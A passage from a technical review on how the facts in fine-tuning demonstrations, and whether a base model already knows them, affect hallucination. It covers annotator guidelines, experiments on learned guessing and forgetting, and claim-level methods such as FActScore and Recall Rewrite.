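While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, but it reversed that order for the final evaluations. Admitting ignorance is truthful but rarely helpful, so the first ordering favors attempting an answer. Ouyang and colleagues were considering training the model to refuse some requests but worried that it might then refuse innocuous ones too.

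The only InstructGPT instructions printed at length are for the people who judged the finished models. According to one example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output shouldn't call the matter unclear, because the question rests on a false premise. This advice helps only those who already know the facts.

WebGPT's demonstrators could end a task without answering if the question was nonsensical or controversial, but the browser had no separate command for a failed search. An attempt that collected no quotations ended without an answer, so such failed searches would have left no refusals for the model to copy.

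ChatGPT's trainers could also avoid questions they couldn't answer, because they wrote both sides of each conversation and could choose what the user asked. People in that position probably ask about things they know or can easily look up. The same applies to part of the InstructGPT dataset, which OpenAI later mixed into ChatGPT's training data, because InstructGPT's annotators wrote some of their own prompts. Real users ask about whatever they need to know, but a model trained on questions chosen by annotators may have seen few reasonable questions go unanswered.

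OASST1 has the clearest rules. Volunteers were told not to dodge a question unless it broke a guideline, and to tell the user when information was unverified. Other volunteers ranked the replies and were told to place an admission of ignorance below a correct answer but above an incorrect one.

That ordering doesn't settle when a volunteer should guess. Suppose a correct reply earns *a* points, an admission earns *b* and a wrong reply earns *c*, with *a* > *b* > *c*. Someone who has a chance *p* of being right does better by answering whenever

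*p* > (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*)

If raters value an admission of ignorance halfway between a wrong answer and a right one, a volunteer should answer when more than 50% sure. If they value it only a tenth of the way up from a wrong answer, the threshold is 10%. Volunteers earned points when others ranked their replies highly, so they had some incentive to follow this rule, although a leaderboard may not have mattered much to most of them. The threshold would have been lower still if raters failed to notice some wrong answers. *p* is the volunteer's chance of being right after searching, which may have little to do with the model's chance of being right.

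Ranking also affects which refusals the model is trained on. If a developer trains only on the top-ranked reply to each question, a correctly ranked "I don't know" is used only when nobody else answered correctly. Suppose three volunteers each have a 65% chance of knowing an answer. If their knowledge is independent, all three fail about 4% of the time, compared with 35% for one person. In practice, many people would miss the same questions, so the true figure would be higher. The refusals used for training would mostly be for hard questions, which the model is also less likely to be able to answer.

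Becker and colleagues' data give a rough ceiling on the number of refusals the volunteers wrote. They used gpt-5-mini to rewrite 3,467 OASST1 answers without the claims outside Qwen3-4B-Base's knowledge, and 302 of the rewritten answers were refusals. Most of these presumably come from the rewriting. If gpt-5-mini left the volunteers' own refusals in place, the volunteers wrote at most 302, or just under 9%, and some of those would have been safety refusals.

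Where the sources document expressions of doubt, the topic of the question usually triggers them. When a question concerned a high-risk topic such as medicine, law or chemistry, OASST1's volunteers had to warn users that a language model can be wrong. Schulman said on Talk RL that InstructGPT-style models had learned in training that they don't know certain things about current events. Both behaviors are sensible, but a model can produce them by recognizing the topic, without using its own uncertainty.

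### Text that came from another model

A collection presented as human-written may contain answers that a model wrote. OASST1's volunteers worked when ChatGPT was newly popular, and the guidelines prohibited copying its text without editing. The project banned users it caught doing so and deleted their contributions. It also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" and mentions of a knowledge cutoff in September 2021, and removed the messages that contained them. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures couldn't catch everything, and they don't estimate how much remained. The full collection also includes 8,576 messages that the project labels as synthetic, about 5% of the total, but these are easy to exclude.

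The phrase search may have left pasted text that was unusually confident. ChatGPT often used those phrases when it declined to answer or added a caveat, so removing text that contained them would take out a larger share of its admissions of ignorance than of its confident answers. Some of the remaining text would also be wrong, since ChatGPT made things up.

When a volunteer pastes in a chatbot's answer, the relevant knowledge gap is between the chatbot and the model being trained. The volunteer's knowledge matters only if they check the answer. Trainers who used OpenAI's model-written suggestions were in a similar position, but OpenAI intended them to use the suggestions. Neither source reports how much model-written text ended up in the demonstrations.

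Many developers had language models write the demonstrations instead of people. Kilcher and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most openly available collections consisted of instructions generated by language models. Others, such as the data behind the open model Vicuna, paired human requests with a model's replies. Any refusals in those replies come from the model, not from an annotator's lack of knowledge.

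### How much of OASST1 was beyond the model

Becker and colleagues' count is the best available measurement of the gap in real demonstrations. They counted 79.4% of claims as known for Qwen3-4B-Base, and they also report how the unknown claims are distributed.

The 3,467 answers contained 64,301 claims, or 18.5 each. Thirty-eight percent of these needed no factual knowledge because they were subjective, depended on the context or followed from general reasoning. That leaves about 11.5 factual claims per answer, of which the model didn't know about 2.4. If every answer had 11.5 factual claims and the unknown ones were scattered at random, only about 7% of answers would contain none:

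0.794^11.5 ≈ 0.07

The real share is probably higher, because some answers have few factual claims and the unknown claims cluster in certain answers. In the answers that became refusals after rewriting, 60.9% of the factual claims were within the model's knowledge, compared with 81.7% in the rest. Even so, an answer can easily fall mostly within a model's knowledge and still contain a couple of details that don't. Sorting whole demonstrations into known and unknown would miss this.

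Even the answers that became refusals consisted mostly of claims within the model's knowledge. The model presumably lacked the fact the user had asked for, and the familiar background wasn't enough to answer the question.

The count could understate or overstate what models don't know. Becker and colleagues define factual knowledge broadly, to include procedures and conventions such as the three-line form of a haiku. Models tend to know such things, so the unknown share among names, dates and figures may well be more than a fifth. On the other hand, nobody checked the volunteers' claims against outside evidence for this count, so a false claim that the model didn't confirm was counted as unknown to the model. Any remaining ChatGPT text would add errors of the same kind.

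The similar result for OLMo 3 7B is reassuring, but the two models answered the questions about the claims somewhat differently. OLMo's answers confirmed the claims 70.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for Qwen. The final figures are nearly equal because a claim can count as known without a confirming answer to every question, and because OLMo also contradicted the claims slightly more often.

OASST1 may not be typical of the demonstrations that companies pay for, and similar counts for other collections are hard to find. LFRQA, a set of long answers that people wrote from retrieved documents, probably contains more that models don't know. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, describe it as full of niche knowledge that calls for retrieval. They also found an extreme case in LIMA, a collection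 that emphasizes helpful, high-quality answers, where one answer cites a 2009 paper to support a statement about the migration of glial cells in the brain. A model that has never learned of the paper can still learn to cite papers from this answer, and might then invent references for other statements.

Wu and colleagues scored each claim in these collections by how confident the model was in it, then labeled the least confident quarter as uncertain. This rule would label a quarter of the claims uncertain even in a collection of facts that every model knows, so the labels don't measure how much the model knew. Running Becker and colleagues' recall test on LFRQA would give a figure to compare with the one for OASST1.

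## Experiments with short factual questions: training on facts the model does not know

To test whether the unknown claims found in real demonstrations do harm, researchers need to change how many unknown facts a model trains on and keep everything else the same. This is easiest with questions that have one-line answers. Researchers take question-answer pairs from a database, ask a base model each question many times, and sort the pairs by whether the model knows the answer. Then they fine-tune copies of the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and test every copy on questions that none of the sets contained.

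The database stands in for a human annotator who always finds the right answer and never writes "I don't know". Most of these experiments therefore test only whether demonstrations can teach guessing.

These experiments also mostly count wrong answers to questions that the model got right before fine-tuning. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, but the cause may not be learned guessing, which the argument from imitation predicts.

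### The cost of learning unknown facts

Later studies build on the work of Gekhman and colleagues, who used EntityQuestions, a collection of questions about facts from Wikipedia, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They kept the training set the same size and varied the share of facts they labeled Unknown, meaning that the base model had never produced a correct answer.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions was highest when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned the rest. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

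accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (*K*/*N*) − 8.3 × (*U*/*N*)

Here *N* is the size of the training set, and *K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the training set is unknown, a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Learning the unknown ones as well should lower its score to about 36.4%.

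The harm also spread to kinds of question that the training set didn't include, with a coefficient of −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the kinds it did include. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model slightly worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behavior of answering without relying on what it knows, but damage to stored facts could also spread in this way.

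Stopping training early prevented most of the harm. The table shows accuracy on all test questions after training on examples from a single category. The test questions include many that the base model couldn't answer.

| Training examples | Stopped at the best point | Trained until the model had learned them |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% |
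| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Long training on unknown facts badly damaged even firmly held knowledge. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

The best training examples were the MaybeKnown facts, which the base model got right with some prompts and wrong with others. They were better than facts the model always got right, mainly because they improved its answers to other questions it was unsure about. When an annotator demonstrates a fact that the model has stored but only sometimes recalls, the demonstration therefore seems to teach the model to find the answer. WeaklyKnown facts, which the model almost never produced, were closer to unknown ones and did harm if training went on too long.

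Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown and training was stopped early, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained on the true answers instead, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. The replacement reduced wrong answers from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but it also reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36%. Even though the refusals in training were matched to the model's own knowledge, the model declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

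### What a model does with unfamiliar questions

The relabeling result suggests that a model's response to a question it can't answer depends on what it saw in training for similar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a precise hypothesis. A model has little to go on when it trains on an unfamiliar example, so it can't easily learn the link between that question and its answer. It can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common among such examples. The best it can do without using the question is

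*P*_unf = argmin_*P* Σ_*i* *L*(*P*, *s*_*i*)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *s*_*i* is the demonstrated answer and *L* is the training loss. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". In supervised fine-tuning, it gives each answer the frequency it had among the unfamiliar examples. For the composers' birthdays discussed earlier, that means a probability of about 1/365 for each date. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on this distribution whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

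To test it, they trained two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one training set, all four letters were equally common. In the other, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while familiar questions still used all four letters. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

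A second test used trivia questions and three sets of demonstrations. The first set gave the true answer to every question. The second gave "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and the third gave the same number of "I don't know" answers to questions chosen at random. On unfamiliar test questions, the model trained on the first set mostly gave wrong answers, while the model trained on the second increasingly said that it didn't know. The model trained on the third said that it didn't know at about the same rate regardless of how familiar the question was.

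These results are the most direct evidence that demonstrations can teach guessing, because Kang and colleagues looked at questions the model couldn't answer and gave some of the models an alternative to answering. The random refusals also support the earlier point that refusals unrelated to a model's knowledge teach it how often to refuse but not when. Kang and colleagues added supporting experiments with another model, Mistral 7B, in the version published in 2025.

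The same fallback appeared under reinforcement learning, where the reward determines the best blind guess. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so guessing among four options earned −1.75 points on average:

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain when abstaining carried no penalty. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions and explains little about partly familiar ones, which are common in practice.

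Wee and Baghdadi tested a mismatch closer to everyday practice, with a larger model in place of the human annotator. LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B each answered a set of trivia questions. Each model's correct answers became demonstrations, and "I don't know" replaced its wrong ones. They then trained the 7B model on each model's demonstrations and tested it on 17,524 new questions. The figures below are averages over one to five passes through the data.

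| Source of the demonstrations | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| The 13B model | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

Wee and Baghdadi report an average increase of 125% in wrong answers, which is the mean of the five percentage increases. But the model trained on the larger model's answers attempted about 1,575 more questions, and about half of the additional answers were right. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal.

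The cause is also uncertain. The 13B model could answer more questions, so its demonstrations contained fewer refusals. The 7B model may have given more wrong answers because it was trained on fewer refusals, whether or not they matched its knowledge. A third training set would separate the two effects if it had as many refusals as the 13B model's set, but on questions the 7B model couldn't answer.

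### How new facts can damage old ones

Kang and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't explain why a model would start getting familiar questions wrong. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that this is a form of forgetting, in which learning new facts disturbs the ones a model already has.

Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 8,000 facts it knew firmly and 8,000 it didn't know. Its accuracy on held-out facts that it also knew firmly peaked at 93% within the first one or two passes over the data, while it was learning the format of the task. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and leveled off once it had learned them. With only known facts in the training set, accuracy didn't fall and ended at about 96%. Larger models followed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ended at about 85–86%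 when half the training facts were unknown, against 95–97% when all were known.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the small model. The pattern reversed for WeaklyKnown facts, where training only on firmly known facts cut accuracy from about 16% to 4–5%, whereas training on the mixture left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice with easy facts may make a model worse at the more effortful recall that weakly known facts need. Matching demonstrations too strictly to a model's knowledge may therefore also have a drawback, which would fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that MaybeKnown facts made better training examples than HighlyKnown ones.

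The simplest fix is to stop the model from learning new facts. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which hold much of its factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the small model learned about 1% of the unknown facts, but it still learned to answer questions in the right format, and its held-out accuracy stayed at 93%.

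A second fix lets the model learn the new facts. In *self-distillation*, the researchers first train the model briefly on known facts and save a copy. As training continues on the full mixture, they penalize the model for moving away from the saved copy's predictions:

loss = (loss on the demonstrated answers) + λ × (difference from the copy's predictions)

Held-out accuracy then ended at 91%, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Methods that penalized changes to the weights, or restricted those changes to a simpler form, reached at most 83%.

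Kaplan and colleagues also tried both fixes on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions with answers written by a language model. Ordinary fine-tuning first raised accuracy on held-out facts from 82% to 87%, then lowered it to 79.5%. Accuracy ended at 85% with self-distillation and 86% with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, and ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy less than three points below the base model's, so this kind of data may do much less damage than the controlled experiments suggest, especially if developers stop training early.

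### Forgetting or learned guessing

The two explanations, learned guessing and damage to stored facts, predict different results when the names in the new facts change. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on either kind should encourage guessing, because the model doesn't know the answers, but only the city-like names resemble those in facts the model has already stored.

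With a million invented places, training on city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on codes lowered it by at most 4. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a simple shortage of storage space is also an unlikely cause. With 10,000 places, the researchers varied how city-like the names were by replacing parts of them with pieces of code. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixed names, and 10.3 for the most city-like names. The loss was larger for names whose internal representations in the base model, before any fine-tuning, more closely resembled those of real cities.

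They explain the pattern by treating the network as a memory that links a representation of each place to an answer. Learning one new fact then changes the score of a country *y* for an old place by

η × ⟨*u*_*y*, *u*_*a* − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*_new, *k*_old⟩

The last factor is the overlap between the representations of the new and old places. The *u* terms are directions in the model's output: *u*_*y* for country *y*, *u*_*a* for the new place's country, and *ū* for the average of what the model was predicting. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each update. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names have similar representations. If enough of these changes add up, Greece scores higher than Italy and the model gets Milan wrong. A code overlaps very little with Milan, so learning its country hardly changes the answer. The account also predicts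 that the model first loses facts whose correct answer was only slightly ahead, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts. Kaplan and colleagues present it as a qualitative explanation that predicts which facts are affected more, but not by how much.

This is good evidence that interference causes the loss of known facts. It is weak evidence against learned guessing, because the test questions were about real places that the model already knew, and Kang and colleagues' hypothesis predicts no fallback on those. To check whether the codes taught the model to guess, researchers would need to train it on a set that included some refusals, then ask it about codes and obscure towns it had never seen. Without refusals in training, the model would probably answer anyway.

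*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports results that are harder to explain by permanent damage. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people by further pre-training it on repeatedly reworded biographies. They used half of those 2,000 people for known facts in fine-tuning and the other half for test questions, and drew unknown facts from the remaining 1,000. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on known facts of all four types. For each of four other copies, they replaced all the known facts of one type with unknown facts.

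| Type of fact | Accuracy when all training facts were known | Accuracy when this type was unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the type with unknown facts fell by more than half, although the model had learned all the tested facts in the same way. The other three types lost about 3% of their accuracy on average. In an equivalent test with real facts from EntityQuestions, the type with unknown facts lost 37%.

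The harm depended both on the number of unknown facts and on whether a type still included known examples. When it did, accuracy fell gradually until unknown facts made up most of the type. When the researchers removed the known examples, even a few unknown facts did severe harm. This matters when annotators look up one kind of detail more than others. If they searched for nearly every exact date in a set of demonstrations, and those dates are new to the model, the model gets almost no practice at recalling dates, even if it knows most of the other facts in the set.

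A remedy tested by Dang and colleagues also suggests that the model hadn't lost the facts themselves. They trained the model on unknown facts and added a small number of known ones at the end. When known facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known examples in throughout training worked less well. The late examples even helped with types of fact that they didn't include. Examples about other people's universities can't restore a deleted birth year, so the model must still have held much of the information.

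Dang and colleagues found a possible reason in the attention layers. After training on unknown facts, the model paid less attention to the person's name when it began its answer, and this drop was associated with the drop in accuracy. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their earlier values reduced the harm. A model that largely ignores the name in "When was Darreus Hsiao born?" can only produce a plausible birth year, much like Kang and colleagues' blind guess, even when it knows the correct year. Learned guessing may therefore also account for some of the lost knowledge.

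The wording of the questions also affected how far the harm spread. In tests that required a short chain of reasoning, Dang and colleagues compared questions with similar wording and questions with similar meaning:

| Test question compared with the training question | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same question | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
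| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

When training harmed answers to one question, the harm spread easily to similarly worded questions with a different meaning, such as from whether a birth year is even to whether it is odd. Reworded questions with the same meaning were much less affected. This looks more like a habit tied to familiar phrases than the loss of a fact, because losing a fact should affect every question that depends on it.

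Kaplan and colleagues used the same question wording for codes and city-like names, but only the city-like names did much harm, so similar wording alone was not enough to cause much harm. Dang and colleagues drew all their invented names from the same lists, so the unknown people's names closely resembled those of the people in the test. The harm may be greatest when both the question and the name resemble those in the test. Kaplan and colleagues' training sets also kept many known facts, which Dang and colleagues found protective.

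*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when a model was fine-tuned on facts about new individuals, its accuracy on earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred steps. It had not yet learned much about the new individuals, so the collapse can't have come from new facts overwriting old ones. One explanation is that fine-tuning disrupts attention and leaves the stored facts mostly intact, though the paper also considers that the stored facts may be corrupted. Including examples about the earlier individuals in the fine-tuning data partly prevented the collapse and helped the model recover.

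However, Kaplan and colleagues found little harm when they updated only the attention layers, even though half the training facts were unknown to the model. If unknown facts directly trained those layers to ignore names, this experiment should have shown harm too. The known facts in the other half may have prevented it. Repeating the attention-only experiment with unknown facts alone would help settle the question.

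### The earlier objections

The evidence suggests that full fine-tuning on missing facts can do harm even when the model stores them. Dang and colleagues updated all the weights in an experiment close to the comparison proposed earlier, between a copy trained on facts it has already learned and one trained on new facts. The copies performed very differently on the affected type of question. Kaplan and colleagues' models stored nearly all the new facts but lost access to other facts as they did so.

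The commenter who raised this objection thought the problem would arise only if fine-tuning left the model's stored knowledge unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues found the reverse for lost knowledge. Updating only the feed-forward layers did as much harm as updating everything, while updating only the attention layers did very little harm. Nobody in these studies ran the same comparison for guessing on unfamiliar questions. A model with frozen feed-forward layers may keep its old facts and still invent answers to questions it can't answer.

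Goldberg's view that memorizing an unknown answer is harmless also looks wrong in these settings. Kang and colleagues' experiments support Goldberg and Schulman's claim about guessing, and the experiments with invented place names support the view that interference is a separate problem.

The results are also compatible with OpenAI's finding that supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination in InstructGPT. In the Alpaca test, ordinary fine-tuning also at first raised accuracy above the base model's, then lowered it.

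### How far the results apply to real demonstrations

All the main experiments except Alpaca and the reasoning tests use answers of a few words or a single letter. In a longer answer, an annotator can hedge one claim without refusing the whole question. The basic effect also appears in long answers, since Becker and colleagues found that removing unknown claims from long demonstrations reduced false claims, though it also led to more refusals.

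The training sets are also extreme, often with half the facts unknown, or all the facts of one type. By contrast, about a fifth of the factual claims in OASST1 were unknown to the models that Becker and colleagues tested. Gekhman and colleagues' formula implies a smaller loss of accuracy at that share, but it came from short questions and one model. The result for types of fact with no known examples also suggests that the average share of unknown facts can be misleading.

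Most of the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest assistants. Dang and colleagues repeated their main test on a 32-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on the affected type fell by 74%. So the effect doesn't disappear quickly as models get larger, though fewer facts in the same demonstrations should be unknown to a larger model.

The number of passes over the data matters less than the early studies suggested. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping early avoided most of the harm, and Kaplan and colleagues saw accuracy fall mainly after the first pass or two. But when Dang and colleagues made every fact of one type unknown, accuracy on that type fell by 52% after one pass and 49% after 20. The model had learned about half of the unknown facts after three passes and over 95% after 20, so the harm didn't grow with the number of new facts learned. Stopping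 early may therefore work well for mixed data but poorly when a whole type of fact is new.

Missing knowledge is only one source of false answers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models to choose which of two similar scientists matched a description. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in one version of the test, and many errors remained even when a model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Demonstrations better matched to a model's knowledge might not prevent such errors.

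No human annotator wrote answers for any of the controlled comparisons. The demonstrations came from databases, invented biographies or other models, and their answers were usually correct and equally blunt for obscure and well-known facts. Human annotators may write "probably" or explain where a date comes from, and they sometimes make mistakes. An experiment could give the same questions to annotators with and without a search engine, then fine-tune copies of one base model on each group's answers. Testing each copy separately on questions the base model could and couldn't answer would show how much the annotators' knowledge affects both kinds of error.

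## Experiments with long answers written from sources

Several studies have fine-tuned models on long answers whose writers could consult documents. These studies come closest to testing what happens when an annotator has a search engine, although in some of them the writer is a model with a search tool rather than a human.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually contains both true and false statements, so marking the whole of it right or wrong would lose most of the information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored each statement separately. Their method splits an answer into short claims, checks each claim against a source such as Wikipedia, and works out what share of the claims the source supports. The FActScore is the average of that share over all answers:

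FActScore = average of (supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer)

Min and colleagues scored biographies by the percentage of their claims that Wikipedia supports, so a biography with 18 supported claims out of 30 scores 60%. They chose biographies because they consist mostly of checkable facts and can cover both famous and obscure people. ChatGPT scored 58.3% when paid checkers reviewed its claims. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and claims late in a biography were less accurate than early ones. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so most later studies use language models as checkers.

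FActScore ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can score well by writing one safe sentence. Min and colleagues exclude refusals, whereas Becker and colleagues count each one as a perfect answer, which would give a model that refused everything 100%. A FActScore therefore means little without the numbers of true claims and refusals.

### Learning from a writer who can search

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported the first clear result in *FLAME*. They had the base model Llama-2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. The model with retrieval stood in for the annotator. Retrieval raised the biographies' accuracy from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and tested both copies, without search, on 183 people.

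The copy trained on the more accurate biographies was less accurate than the copy trained on biographies written from memory, at 35.7% against 37.9%. Both made about 13 true claims per biography, but the first made 23.7 false claims and the second 21.8. The difference is small, and the stand-in was a poor annotator, since nearly half its claims lacked support. But errors in the demonstrations can't explain the result, because the biographies written from memory contained more errors.

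The effect was much larger in preference training, which shows a model two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. When the biography written with documents always counted as the better one, accuracy fell to 23.5%, with 34.9 false claims per biography. When both biographies came from the model's memory and their FActScores determined the better one, accuracy rose to 41.6%. The rise is less informative than the fall, because the training rewarded the same score that the test measured. Biographies written from documents probably stood out because they contained details the model couldn't have supplied from memory, and training on the contrast seems to have taught it to include more details of that kind.

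Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on increasing shares of LFRQA, a dataset of 14,016 answers that people wrote using retrieved documents. They then tested the model on biographies and on WildHalu, a set of prompts about real-world entities, many of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Share of LFRQA used | True claims, biographies | True claims, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.5% | 82.2% |
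| 40% | 53.4% | 79.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 75.3% |
| 100% | 50.2% | 73.8% |

The decline could be due to more training alone, since the full set is ten times the size of the smallest one. For comparison, Wu and colleagues removed the claims the model was least confident about and had GPT-4o join the rest into new answers. With these edited answers, truthfulness rose as the training set grew. The amount of training therefore can't explain the decline by itself, although GPT-4o's rewriting may also have made a difference.

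Removing the claims made the model less helpful, according to a GPT-4o judge that compared its answers with those of a model trained on LIMA. Adding LIMA to the training data made the model more helpful. When the training set included all of LFRQA, adding LIMA raised the helpfulness score on biographies from 15.6 to 26.3 but lowered truthfulness from 50.2% to 46.8%. However, Wu and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore correctness, so it could score invented details as highly as real ones. Some of the helpfulness lost through filtering may have been false detail that a user is better off without.

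### Rewriting an answer to fit the model

Becker and colleagues use their test for known claims in a method for editing demonstrations, which they call Recall Rewrite. As before, a claim counts as known if, of the base model's answers to the five questions about it, at least two confirm it and at most two contradict it. gpt-5-mini then rewrites the annotator's answer without the unknown claims, but keeps statements that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions. If too little remains to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal instead.

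Take an invented example. A user asks who Elsa Maring was, and an annotator looks her up and writes: "Elsa Maring was a Norwegian composer. She was born in Bergen on March 14, 1871, studied in Leipzig and wrote two operas. Her songs are the best place to start." The base model's answers might give these counts:

| Claim | Questions with a confirming answer | Questions with a contradicting answer | Result |
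|---|---|---|---|
| She was a Norwegian composer | 5 | 0 | Keep |
| She was born in Bergen | 3 | 2 | Keep |
| She was born on March 14, 1871 | 0 | 5 | Remove |
| She studied in Leipzig | 1 | 0 | Remove |
| She wrote two operas | 3 | 3 | Remove |
| Her songs are the best place to start | Not tested | Not tested | Keep |

One question can count in both columns because the model answers it twice. The new demonstration reads, "Elsa Maring was a Norwegian composer, born in Bergen. Her songs are the best place to start." If the user had asked only for her date of birth, nothing useful would remain, so the demonstration would become a refusal.

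Different thresholds would change the answer. If one confirming question were enough, the rule would keep Leipzig. If it allowed no contradictions, it would remove Bergen, and if it ignored contradictions, it would keep the two operas.

Recall Rewrite checks claims against the model's answers rather than the facts, so it can remove a true claim and would keep a false one that the model also gives. For example, one OASST1 volunteer correctly wrote that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method removed the volunteer's figure.

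Recall Rewrite sometimes removes claims that the model knows. In one demonstration, a volunteer gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania. The model gave that year in nine of ten answers, but the questions also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one, so the method removed the claim. About 5% of the claims it removed from OASST1 were confirmed by at least six of the ten answers. Processing the 3,468 demonstrations cost $44.

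### Five versions of the same demonstrations

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the volunteers' original OASST1 answers and on four altered versions. The first follows Lin and colleagues' method, FLAME, in which the base model writes its own answers to prompts that call for facts. The second, Evidence Rewrite, also starts from the model's own answers but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. The third uses Wu and colleagues' filter, which removes from the volunteers' answers the claims the model is least confident about. The fourth is Recall Rewrite.

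Each model then wrote answers on 500 people and 500 WildHalu entities. The table gives rounded counts of true claims. The counts of false claims follow from these counts and the share of claims that were true.

| Demonstrations | Biographies: refused | True / false claims | Share true | WildHalu: refused | True / false claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' answers | 4 | 5,100 / 9,000 | 36.0% | 2 | 8,100 / 2,500 | 76.6% |
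| Model's own answers (FLAME) | 6 | 5,100 / 9,800 | 34.0% | 6 | 7,900 / 2,900 | 73.0% |
| Own answers, fact-checked (Evidence Rewrite) | 6 | 3,700 / 5,000 | 42.3% | 1 | 7,800 / 1,900 | 80.1% |
| Volunteers' answers, confidence filter | 3 | 5,000 / 6,100 | 45.1% | 0 | 8,100 / 1,900 | 81.2% |
| Volunteers' answers, Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,600 / 2,000 | 56.2% | 55 | 6,200 / 1,200 | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite produced the most accurate answers but the fewest true claims. On biographies, it lost about 2,500 true claims and avoided 7,000 false ones, a good tradeoff for most purposes. On WildHalu, where the model was already right about three-quarters of the time, it lost 1,900 true claims and avoided only 1,300 false ones. The confidence filter removed fewer false claims but kept almost all the true ones, so someone who wants detailed answers and can check them might reasonably prefer it.

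The headline FActScores exaggerate Recall Rewrite's advantage. On biographies, it scored 76.4%, against 34.1% for the volunteers' original answers, but the 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of those points. A fairer comparison covers only the 248 people whom both models wrote about, where 48.5% of the claims were true after training on the original answers and 56.3% after Recall Rewrite. So less than half of the 20-point gain in the table comes from writing better biographies, and the rest comes from declining the harder ones. By the same calculation, most of the gain on WildHalu comes from better answers.

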